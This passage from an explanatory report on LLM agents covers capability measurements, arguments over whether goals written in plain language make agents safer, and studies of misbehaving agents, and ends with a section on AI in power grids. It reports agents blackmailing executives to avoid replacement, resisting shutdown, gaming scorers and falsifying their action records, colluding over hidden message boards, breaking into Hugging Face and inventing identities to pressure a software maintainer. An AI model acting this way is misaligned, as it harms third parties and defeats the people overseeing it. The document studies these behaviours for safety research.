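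Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because they stay in the text the model reads. An agent that has tried the same useless search three times may well try it again. Such mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed in work that has no equivalent of a failed test. If Auto-GPT's blog posts drifted off the subject, nothing in its loop would reveal this unless the model itself detected it.

### How long a task agents can complete

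The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each agent try every task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

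METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50% for any b.

On METR's scale, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then introduced a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's figure by 55% and lowered the figures for some versions of GPT-4. The choice of tasks therefore affects the estimates considerably, but the effect is small compared with the change over time. On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

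In February 2026, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours 30 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of those tasks are long. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. If an agent succeeds at nearly all of them, the curve has to extend far beyond the data to reach 50%, and a few results can move it a long way. *How to game the METR plot* had already made a similar complaint about shorter tasks, only 14 of which fell in the range that mattered most for the models of the time. Succeeding at one or two more could therefore noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

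In November 2026, METR published new results from tests that include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

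The new tests also include work that requires judgment, which the models did worse at. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because RL works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

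### The gap between 50% and 80%

Many jobs need an agent that succeeds more than half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5 it was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, before the correction, it was 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. By those estimates, Opus 4.6 could do half the tasks that take a person nearly two working days but would fail about one in five of those that take an hour.

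If mistakes were independent and equally likely in every minute of the work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32). The actual gap is larger, partly because agents can do some tasks reliably and cannot do others at all. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group.

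However, METR calculates both horizons from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, h and b. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and as METR (2026) points out, the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not become worse at any task. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

### Agents in real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions, and most have a result that a program can check. The people METR times are also new to the task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR says an 8-hour horizon therefore does not mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

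OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest that the difference is large. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing the software that runs finished models (25%). Work that looked finished could still contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

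These figures imply a 50% horizon of a few hours, perhaps a tenth of the working-week horizon reported for METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's results greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The two measures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI here counts a task as a failure if a person had to step in at all, and its staff know their projects well. Naam's argument is stronger against using METR's curve to predict when whole jobs will be automated than against the curve itself. Even so, the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

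Agents can also matter without working alone. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, even though its researchers used the models mainly as assistants. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

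Companies already use agents heavily, at least for software. TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, and that a tenth of researchers spent $23,000 or more. Outside the AI companies, use is broader but often more limited. The US tax authority announced in November 2025 that it would use agents in three of its offices, including the one that handles appeals.

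Agents' permissions vary as much as their uses. A test version of Windows 11, also released in November 2025, included agents that could read and change a user's personal files in the background. The next month ByteDance released an agent that could be built into a phone's operating system and use other apps for the owner. Several Chinese apps, including the payment service Alipay, blocked or restricted it over privacy and security. What an agent can do therefore depends partly on whether other companies let it use their apps.

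### Herd's prediction

When Auto-GPT appeared, Herd expected "an internet full of LLM-bots" within a year. He thought the loop would add some abilities that people had and LLMs lacked, such as planning and remembering what they had done. He expected rapid improvement because the first version had taken only a few days to program. ChaosGPT made him feel a visceral fear for the first time that AI could destroy humanity, because anyone could now give a dangerous goal to a program that would become more capable with every new model.

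He was also more hopeful than before about controlling such systems. They received their goals in English and reasoned in English, so people could read what they were doing. He warned that an agent might still misinterpret its goal or lose track of it while pursuing subgoals, and that its behaviour could change if it kept learning.

Other readers drew different conclusions. One was less worried after seeing Auto-GPT because it planned so badly. Another wrote that it had been a mistake to take comfort in the idea that GPT models were not agents, and that the mistake would become very clear within 18 months.

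In a later review of his post, Herd wrote that progress had been slower than he expected. Models had been worse at step-by-step reasoning than he thought until companies trained them specifically for it. Agents also had trouble reading web pages until they could process images of them. In *My research agenda and work*, he says he was "largely wrong about speed and ordering". Memory and planning software did not quickly make the models of 2023 useful. Models' reasoning improved first, and such software is only now becoming useful in coding agents.

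He predicted that people would build LLMs into agents and that these agents would become central to AI safety. That main prediction has held up much better than his timing. He still thinks there is a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI able to take over the world will be an LLM with additions of this kind. The reader who was reassured by Auto-GPT's planning was right about that program, but could not infer much about later ones from it.

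### Whether goals in plain language make agents safer

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini were more hopeful than Herd. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), they compare LLM agents with older agents that learned their goals through reinforcement learning. In one experiment they cite, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. An LLM agent needs no such reward, because its owner can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model does not treat turning a brick over as following that instruction.

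RL can also teach an agent to value the means to its goal. An agent trained to open chests with keys, where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys when there were more than it needed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an LLM agent would understand that extra keys are useless. They add that people, or even a weaker AI, could read the agent's plans and stop it if it planned to seize power.

They show what this could mean for the risk by using Carlsmith's estimates, which assume that people build AI able to plan and act across a wide range of goals:

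0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

The first number is the probability that safe systems will be much harder to build than similar unsafe ones. The second is the probability that some system will then seek power, the third that this will permanently disempower humanity, and the fourth that the result will be an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest dividing the first and third by ten and the second by two, which gives an overall probability of 0.05%. More modest reductions give 1.9%. They offer these numbers as illustrations. Both tenfold reductions depend on the agent actually following the goals and plans written in its text, so if it doesn't, most of the reduction in risk disappears.

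Part of their argument has held up. People do direct today's agents in ordinary language, and the agents understand most requests well enough that nobody has to define "stack" mathematically. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treated RL agents as an alternative to LLM agents, whereas companies now use RL to train the models inside LLM agents. This brings back the problem with the Lego brick. A model rewarded whenever the tests pass might learn to change the tests instead of fixing the shop's discount. METR has to use both software and human reviewers to check its results for such tricks.

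They also argued that a model with its own secret goals would have difficulty pursuing them, because nobody tells it that its answers control an agent. That was a reasonable description of Park's simulated town. In the shop example, however, the text lists the tools before the model writes anything, so the model has the information it would need to steer the agent.

The claim that people can read an agent's plans still holds, but less strongly than before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) describes tests of what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of problems, while the earlier GPT-5.5 reached the top of the scale on four. The more a model can work out without writing anything down, the less people can learn from its text about why it acts. This matters most for short plans, because a week-long project still requires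 notes and commands that people can inspect.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the safest course might be to keep a model like GPT-4 and give it better memory and tools. Companies have instead built agents with much more capable models, so the 0.05% estimate applies to a kind of agent that they mostly have not built. The more modest claim, that LLM agents are easier to instruct and supervise than agents trained only by RL, is still plausible. The next section covers experiments on whether LLM agents follow their instructions.

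An agent that follows instructions well is also more useful to people who want to do harm. Yum argued in 2024 that work on making AI follow human intentions could therefore reduce safety overall. Kirk-Giannini replied that he shared many of Yum's concerns, but that the paper had claimed only a reduction in the risk of people losing control of AI. A successful ChaosGPT would not refute that claim, because it would be doing what its owner had asked.

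## Do LLM agents pursue goals nobody gave them?

When researchers report that an AI system pursued a goal of its own, they may mean any of three things. The coding agent from the previous section, which had to repair an online shop's discount, could do each of them. If it keeps working until a customer who spends exactly €100 gets 10% off, it is pursuing its assigned goal. If it rewrites the tests so that they pass while the customer still pays full price, it is pursuing a scored goal, meaning that it aims for whatever it infers will earn a good mark, based on how somebody checks its work. If it tries to prevent its own replacement whether it is repairing the discount, booking flights or summarising meetings, it has a persistent goal, which stays the same across unrelated situations.

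An experimenter can tell assigned, scored and persistent goals apart by changing the instructions and the way of checking the work separately. If the goal is assigned, new instructions should change what the agent does. If it is scored, a new way of checking the work should change what the agent does, even if the instructions stay the same. Only a persistent goal should stay the same when both change. A scored goal is a borderline case of a goal that nobody gave, because a developer chose the tests but nobody told the agent to make them pass by any means.

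### How hard models try

Everitt and colleagues, whose ratio for goal-directedness appeared in the first section, tested agents only on assigned goals. The agents stacked simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. An agent could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

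Measuring repeatedly greatly reduces errors. Suppose one block is 8 cm tall and another is 9 cm. An agent that measures each block once will put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. If it measures each block 16 times and averages the results, it will get the order wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

The researchers first recorded how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They used these errors to simulate how tall a tower the model would build if it estimated every block's height that accurately, and compared this with the towers it actually built. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some runs, the software also replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

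Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall could be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a worse pair of towers than it could have.

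The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that how hard a model tries is a fairly stable trait. Effort also differed from skill. GPT-4o could build a specified set of towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell well short of what it could do.

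A model that has goals may still have a low ratio, because companies also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. Everitt and colleagues note this possibility but did not measure whether models pursue any goal other than the one in the instructions. They also had to leave out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions, so their findings apply to a kind of model that companies have since replaced.

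They do not assume that a perfect score would be desirable. Someone trying to make money should not use every ability they have, since those may include the ability to commit fraud.

### Cheating knowingly

METR (2025) examined the reasoning of models that cheated in its tests and concluded that they were aware that users did not want them to cheat, and cheated anyway. This fits the goal of getting a high score better than the goal of doing the assigned task. A model with only the second goal would have no reason to submit a result that it had just described as something other than what the user asked for.

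The finding also weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that an LLM agent would understand its owner and therefore would not cheat with the Lego bricks. METR's models apparently understood their instructions but did not follow them, so understanding alone is not enough.

### Blackmail and shutdown

The best-known tests for goals that nobody assigned are about self-preservation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had 16 models from several companies manage email at a fictional firm. Each model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

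A model facing replacement might use blackmail to protect its assigned goal, which its replacement would not pursue. To test this, the researchers changed the scenario so that the replacement would have the same goal. Some models still used blackmail, so loyalty to the assigned goal does not explain all of it. None of the models used blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals.

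The blackmail experiment is one of the better candidates for evidence of a persistent goal. Its serious weakness is that the emails put a threat and a useful secret side by side, as a thriller would, so the model may have continued the story in the obvious way. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the set-up was artificial. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This difference shows that the model's reading of the situation affected its behaviour, but it does not show what the model was trying to achieve. Evidence of a persistent goal would require the same behaviour in unrelated jobs that do not resemble a story about an AI fighting for survival.

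Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested a situation much closer to the coffee-fetching robot. A model worked through simple maths problems and then received a warning that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next one. In Palisade's first results, from 2025, the instructions asked models to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in one. A later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reported interference in up to 97% of runs for some combinations of model and instructions.

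Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the model had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told o3 that allowing the shutdown took priority even over finishing the problems, it complied every time. This looks like a model pursuing an assigned goal whose limit was unclear. The clearer instruction is like telling the coffee robot that obeying a shutdown matters more than fetching the coffee.

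Palisade's later paper partly answers this objection. Several newer models sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. But how often they did so depended strongly on the instructions' wording, including whether it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. A strong preference for survival should make the wording matter less, although a weak one could produce the same pattern. The experiments show that some models will disable an off switch, which answers the practical question raised by the coffee robot. They don't show whether the models do so to finish the problems or to keep running.

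### Apes and anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were quick to see human traits in the animals, relied heavily on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, think research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

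The criticism applies most to the blackmail experiment if people take it as evidence of a survival instinct. It applies less to Everitt and colleagues, who defined what they were measuring in advance and compared each model with random choice. The shutdown experiments fall in between because DeepMind's reply added a comparison that the first version lacked.

A single case of blackmail shows that a model is capable of it, which is a fair reason to publish the result as a warning to companies. To explain why the model did it, however, researchers need the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

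Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) raise a different doubt in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether models that fail are consistently pursuing the wrong thing or are merely erratic. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts. Bias is the part that is the same each time, and variance is the part that changes:

incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. In several of their experiments, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

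If this pattern holds for the most capable agents, their failures on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the plans of a determined opponent. But the measure is based on results, which can vary widely among agents with the same aim. If a hundred agents all tried to trick a scorer, but used different methods and failed in different ways, they could appear incoherent even though they all had the same aim. Something close to this happened in July 2026.

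### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down. METR's evidence for what an agent believed or wanted is mostly those written reasons.

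The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a target program with a known weakness. The agent had to use that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and its instructions warned that any other method would fail. The test's developers estimate that for roughly 30% to 40% of the targets, nobody can get the flag by using the weakness. They did not intend this, and the agents were not told about it.

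OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep separate. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. The main exchange began when an agent that had judged its task impossible asked the others for ideas. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

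According to METR, an agent could then have got full marks by submitting the flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they inferred that the scorer would also read a record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not using such a check, but the agents spent the next several days looking for ways to fool one, such as replacing the targets with easier ones, falsifying the record or tampering with the scoring.

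The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part, looking for information about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, they reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day.

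### What the agents were after

The first accounts of the attack described it as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. A month later, METR interpreted most of them as mainly trying to understand the scorer. It used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, and an agent could have several reasons.

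| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

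In the same analysis, the main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail and says the two reasons were often hard to separate. The earlier reading was therefore more incomplete than wrong.

The difference between the two readings still matters for deciding which kind of goal the agents had. An agent that steals an answer might care only about finding the flag. These agents could already produce the flag, so information about the scorer was useful to them mainly for getting a better mark. They also knew that their instructions allowed only one method. The attack is therefore a clear example of a scored goal, although the agents had partly imagined the scoring.

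OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the test, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls them "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The two descriptions are compatible because the agents pursued a result that the test had set up, but in a way that defeated the test's purpose of measuring whether they could use a particular weakness.

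### Agents that gave up their own score

Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain by a wish for a high score. Many tried experiments that were likely to end their own attempt, because the result might show other agents how to cheat. One agent, which METR calls EARLY[big], still had most of its budget. Other agents urged it to end its run so that they could learn how the scorer responded. It eventually agreed, after writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

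This reasoning works only if the agent counts other agents' scores as well as its own. Suppose it has a 2% chance of passing if it continues and no chance if it runs the experiment. Suppose also that the experiment would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. An agent that cares only about its own score should continue, but one that counts every pass equally should run the experiment, because it adds two expected passes among the other agents and gives up 0.02 of its own.

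The agents may have been generally inclined to help one another, which would be closer to a persistent goal, but there are simpler explanations. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had in some cases taught them to work with other agents, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. All the agents were also taking the same test, so we can't tell from the attack whether they would make similar sacrifices in an unrelated situation.

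The sacrifices count against one popular explanation, that the agents were trying to survive. Some accepted what one of them called "permadeath" to help the others. Most of the agents ran on the same model, so these sacrifices fit Bostrom's remark about software that can copy itself. But the agents did acquire things that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, such as computing infrastructure and access to other people's accounts.

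### Ethics and concealment

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent, however, called the activity malicious and decided to stay out. A third asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. An agent that had played a large part in the attack vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that proposed it complied.

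METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered telling a human, but none that did. One wrote that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others saw no easy way to contact anyone.

At least a fifth of the agents in these transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. In the cases METR examined, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Agents sometimes gave malicious uploads harmless-looking descriptions, but METR found little reasoning about how to hide from humans.

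That last finding depends on how well METR could search the transcripts. Most were very long, and three investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read for them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. METR found no sign that Sol lied, but says it might not have noticed. The investigators could not run new tests on the internal OpenAI model behind about 95% of the agents, because the company had withdrawn it from use. A stronger conclusion about motives would need tests that change the task or the scoring to see what the model does.

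### Earlier signs in training

The behaviour began before ExploitGym. In May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open because it had no internet access. It spent a long time trying to get around this. A few days later, another agent needed a file about proteins that it could not reach, so it left a note asking whether any other agent could upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own.

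The model behind most of the July attack was in training during this period. If the notes ever helped an agent finish a training task, RL would have strengthened the habit of leaving and reading them. METR did not investigate this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose. It reports that several researchers said that since May the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards.

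The agents left notes both in work on proteins and in computer security. Because these situations are unrelated, the habit meets part of the test for a persistent goal. However, the agents kept the same method rather than the same goal, since they left notes to get a database file in May and a better mark in July.

### 122 runs in London

A smaller incident followed within two weeks, when agents in a computer security test at AISI acted against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. To see what the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

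AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test in 10 of the runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

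In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that agents nearly succeeded in several cases.

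AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at the task. Nobody told the agent to deceive people, but it seems to have done so to solve the challenge, not to trick whoever marked it. The episode is therefore closer to the pursuit of an assigned goal than the attack on Hugging Face was. However, the agent crossed limits that AISI had thought too obvious to state. Its instructions did not forbid manipulating people or using the internet in this way.

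Badly designed tasks again contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was affecting real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, its messages would be weaker evidence that it was willing to deceive humans, though the danger to the maintainer would have been the same.

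The AISI agent deceived people at length, which is an important difference from the events at OpenAI. METR found that the OpenAI agents rarely tried to deceive people, and one of them vetoed a single polite email. Training may account for the contrast, because the agents in the two episodes ran mainly on different models. The OpenAI agents also had many other agents to consult, which sometimes restrained them.

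### What the episodes add to the tests

One objection to the blackmail experiment does not apply to these episodes, because nobody wrote a story that invited the agents to attack Hugging Face or invent false identities, and the companies and people they targeted were real. The agents were also much more persistent than the models in the block-stacking tests. An agent in these episodes spent days studying a scorer, while a model in the 2025 tests measured each block only once.

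They are weaker evidence in other respects. Both took place in tests that told agents to break into software, with safeguards switched off, so they show little about agents doing ordinary tasks such as booking a flight. Neither included planned comparisons, such as running the same agents with only solvable tasks or with a different scorer. Summerfield and colleagues' warning about anecdotes therefore applies, particularly to the agents' more dramatic remarks about sacrifice. The number of agents that joined the attack is more informative than any quotation. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

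In the shutdown tests, a clear statement of priorities was enough to make o3 comply. The Hugging Face attack also makes that result less reassuring, because the agents in July had been clearly told to use only one method and understood that the attack broke this instruction. Better instructions might have prevented some of the behaviour at AISI, but they cannot be a general solution if agents see a rule and decide that an impossible task justifies breaking it.

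### Does it matter that the goals came from the task?

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A reader of the post suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways of doing that.

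If LLM agents misbehave only to complete the task they were given, their misbehaviour is more likely to appear during testing. A model with a persistent goal of its own would have a reason to behave well in every test until people trusted it, but an agent pursuing only its present task has no reason to wait. Developers can also make misbehaviour less likely by removing impossible tasks and checking that their scoring rewards what they want. AISI is adding checks of this kind, along with tighter limits on internet access and software that monitors the agents while they work.

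This is less reassuring when an agent's goal is to score well. Such an agent will behave well wherever it expects the scorer to check, including in tests of its honesty. The agents at OpenAI went to great lengths to appear honest to a scorer that did not exist. If developers respond by checking more strictly for cheating, they may get agents that hide it better, unless the checks are hard to fool.

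The source of the goal also makes no difference to the victim. Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in whether the agents wanted freedom or a better score. The coffee robot needed only a task to have a reason to resist being switched off. Developers cannot be sure of removing every impossible task, because they often do not know which ones are impossible, and ExploitGym's developers did not mean to include any.

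The most important difference for the risk of takeover is how long a goal lasts. Much of the activity against Hugging Face stopped on July 12, when the runs of a large group of agents ended early for reasons METR could not determine. An agent whose goal ends with its task has little reason to prepare for the following year. This protection weakens as companies assign longer tasks, and it does not apply to a model that learns the same harmful methods in training and brings them to every new task.

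To judge which case applies, researchers would need to know how training produces these tendencies. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and, for the most serious ones, to investigate what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

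## How is AI used to run power grids, and how can it fail?

Power grids run on software very different from the LLM agents of July 2026, which could plan for days and did things nobody had asked them to do. Grid software controls generators and switches that whole countries depend on, but each program has one narrow job, and engineers wrote most of its rules by hand. AI, meaning software that learned its behaviour from data, mostly has a supporting role, though people who say that AI in power grids deserves more worry than chatbots often assume that it already operates the switches.

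### Keeping supply equal to demand

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current shows whether they are doing so. It should be 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in Europe and Australia, and 60 Hz in North America. In a conventional power station, a heavy turbine and generator spin in step with this frequency. If customers draw more power than the turbines receive from steam or water, the difference comes from the energy stored in the machines' rotation. The machines slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. If customers draw less, the machines speed up and the frequency rises.

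Automatic controls respond first. Within seconds, batteries and the speed regulators in power stations add power when the frequency falls and reduce it when the frequency rises. Over the next few minutes, the central program described in the first section, the automatic grid controller, brings the frequency back to its target. Human operators have time to start another power station or change the schedule only after these controls have acted. If the frequency falls too far, relays disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Engineers call this load shedding, and in continental Europe it begins at 49 Hz.

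### The first seconds after a power station fails

Suppose a power station producing 1.5 gigawatts (GW) fails in a system that is supplying 30 GW. The swing equation gives the speed at which the frequency starts to fall:

rate of frequency change = nominal frequency × lost power ÷ (2 × inertia constant × system size)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply the whole system. If it is 4 seconds, the result is:

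50 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 0.31 Hz per second

The machines hold 4 × 30 = 120 gigajoules of energy. In the first second, they give up 1.5 gigajoules, or 1.25%, to make up for the missing 1.5 GW. The energy of a spinning object depends on the square of its speed, so their speed falls by only about half that percentage. The grid's frequency falls in proportion, by about 0.31 Hz from 50 Hz.

If nothing responded, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in about 3.2 seconds, when an operator would hardly have read the alarm. If automatic controls steadily replaced the lost power over three seconds, the frequency would stop falling at about 49.5 Hz. If they took ten seconds, it would still reach 49 Hz after about four seconds, and customers would lose power. In a system ten times as large with the same inertia constant, the same loss would make the frequency fall a tenth as fast.

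### Planning for the next failure

Operators cannot react in three seconds, so they try to run the grid in a way that would let it survive the loss of any one component, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. Engineers call this the N − 1 rule, because a grid with N components has to work with N − 1 of them.

Operators use a power-flow calculation to check that the grid meets the rule. It takes what each power station produces and each area uses, and works out the voltage at every point and the flow on every line. Operators repeat the calculation with a different component missing each time. If a line would overload in one of these cases, they change the schedule before anything fails.

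Voltage needs separate attention because it varies from place to place, whereas frequency is nearly the same across the grid. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so a grid carrying little power can have too much voltage. If that happens, power stations disconnect to prevent damage.

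### Five uses of AI, by direct control

The uses of AI in grids differ mainly in how much happens before a person approves it.

| Use | What the AI produces | Direct control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Expected demand, wind and sunshine | None, though other software may act on the forecast | In routine service |
| Fault detection | A warning, or a signal to open a circuit breaker | None for a warning, a great deal for a breaker | Some tools in service, others emerging |
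| Advice to operators | A recommended action | None unless the operator accepts | Early use and trials |
| Faster power-flow calculation | Estimated flows and voltages | None | Mostly research |
| Automatic switching | Commands to lines, substations or power stations | Full | Research, mostly in simulators |

Forecasting is the most established use because grid operators have years of records to train on and learn within hours whether a forecast was right. Forecasting matters more as wind and solar power grow. If a country expects 20 GW of solar power and the forecast is 5% too high, the country is short by 1 GW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

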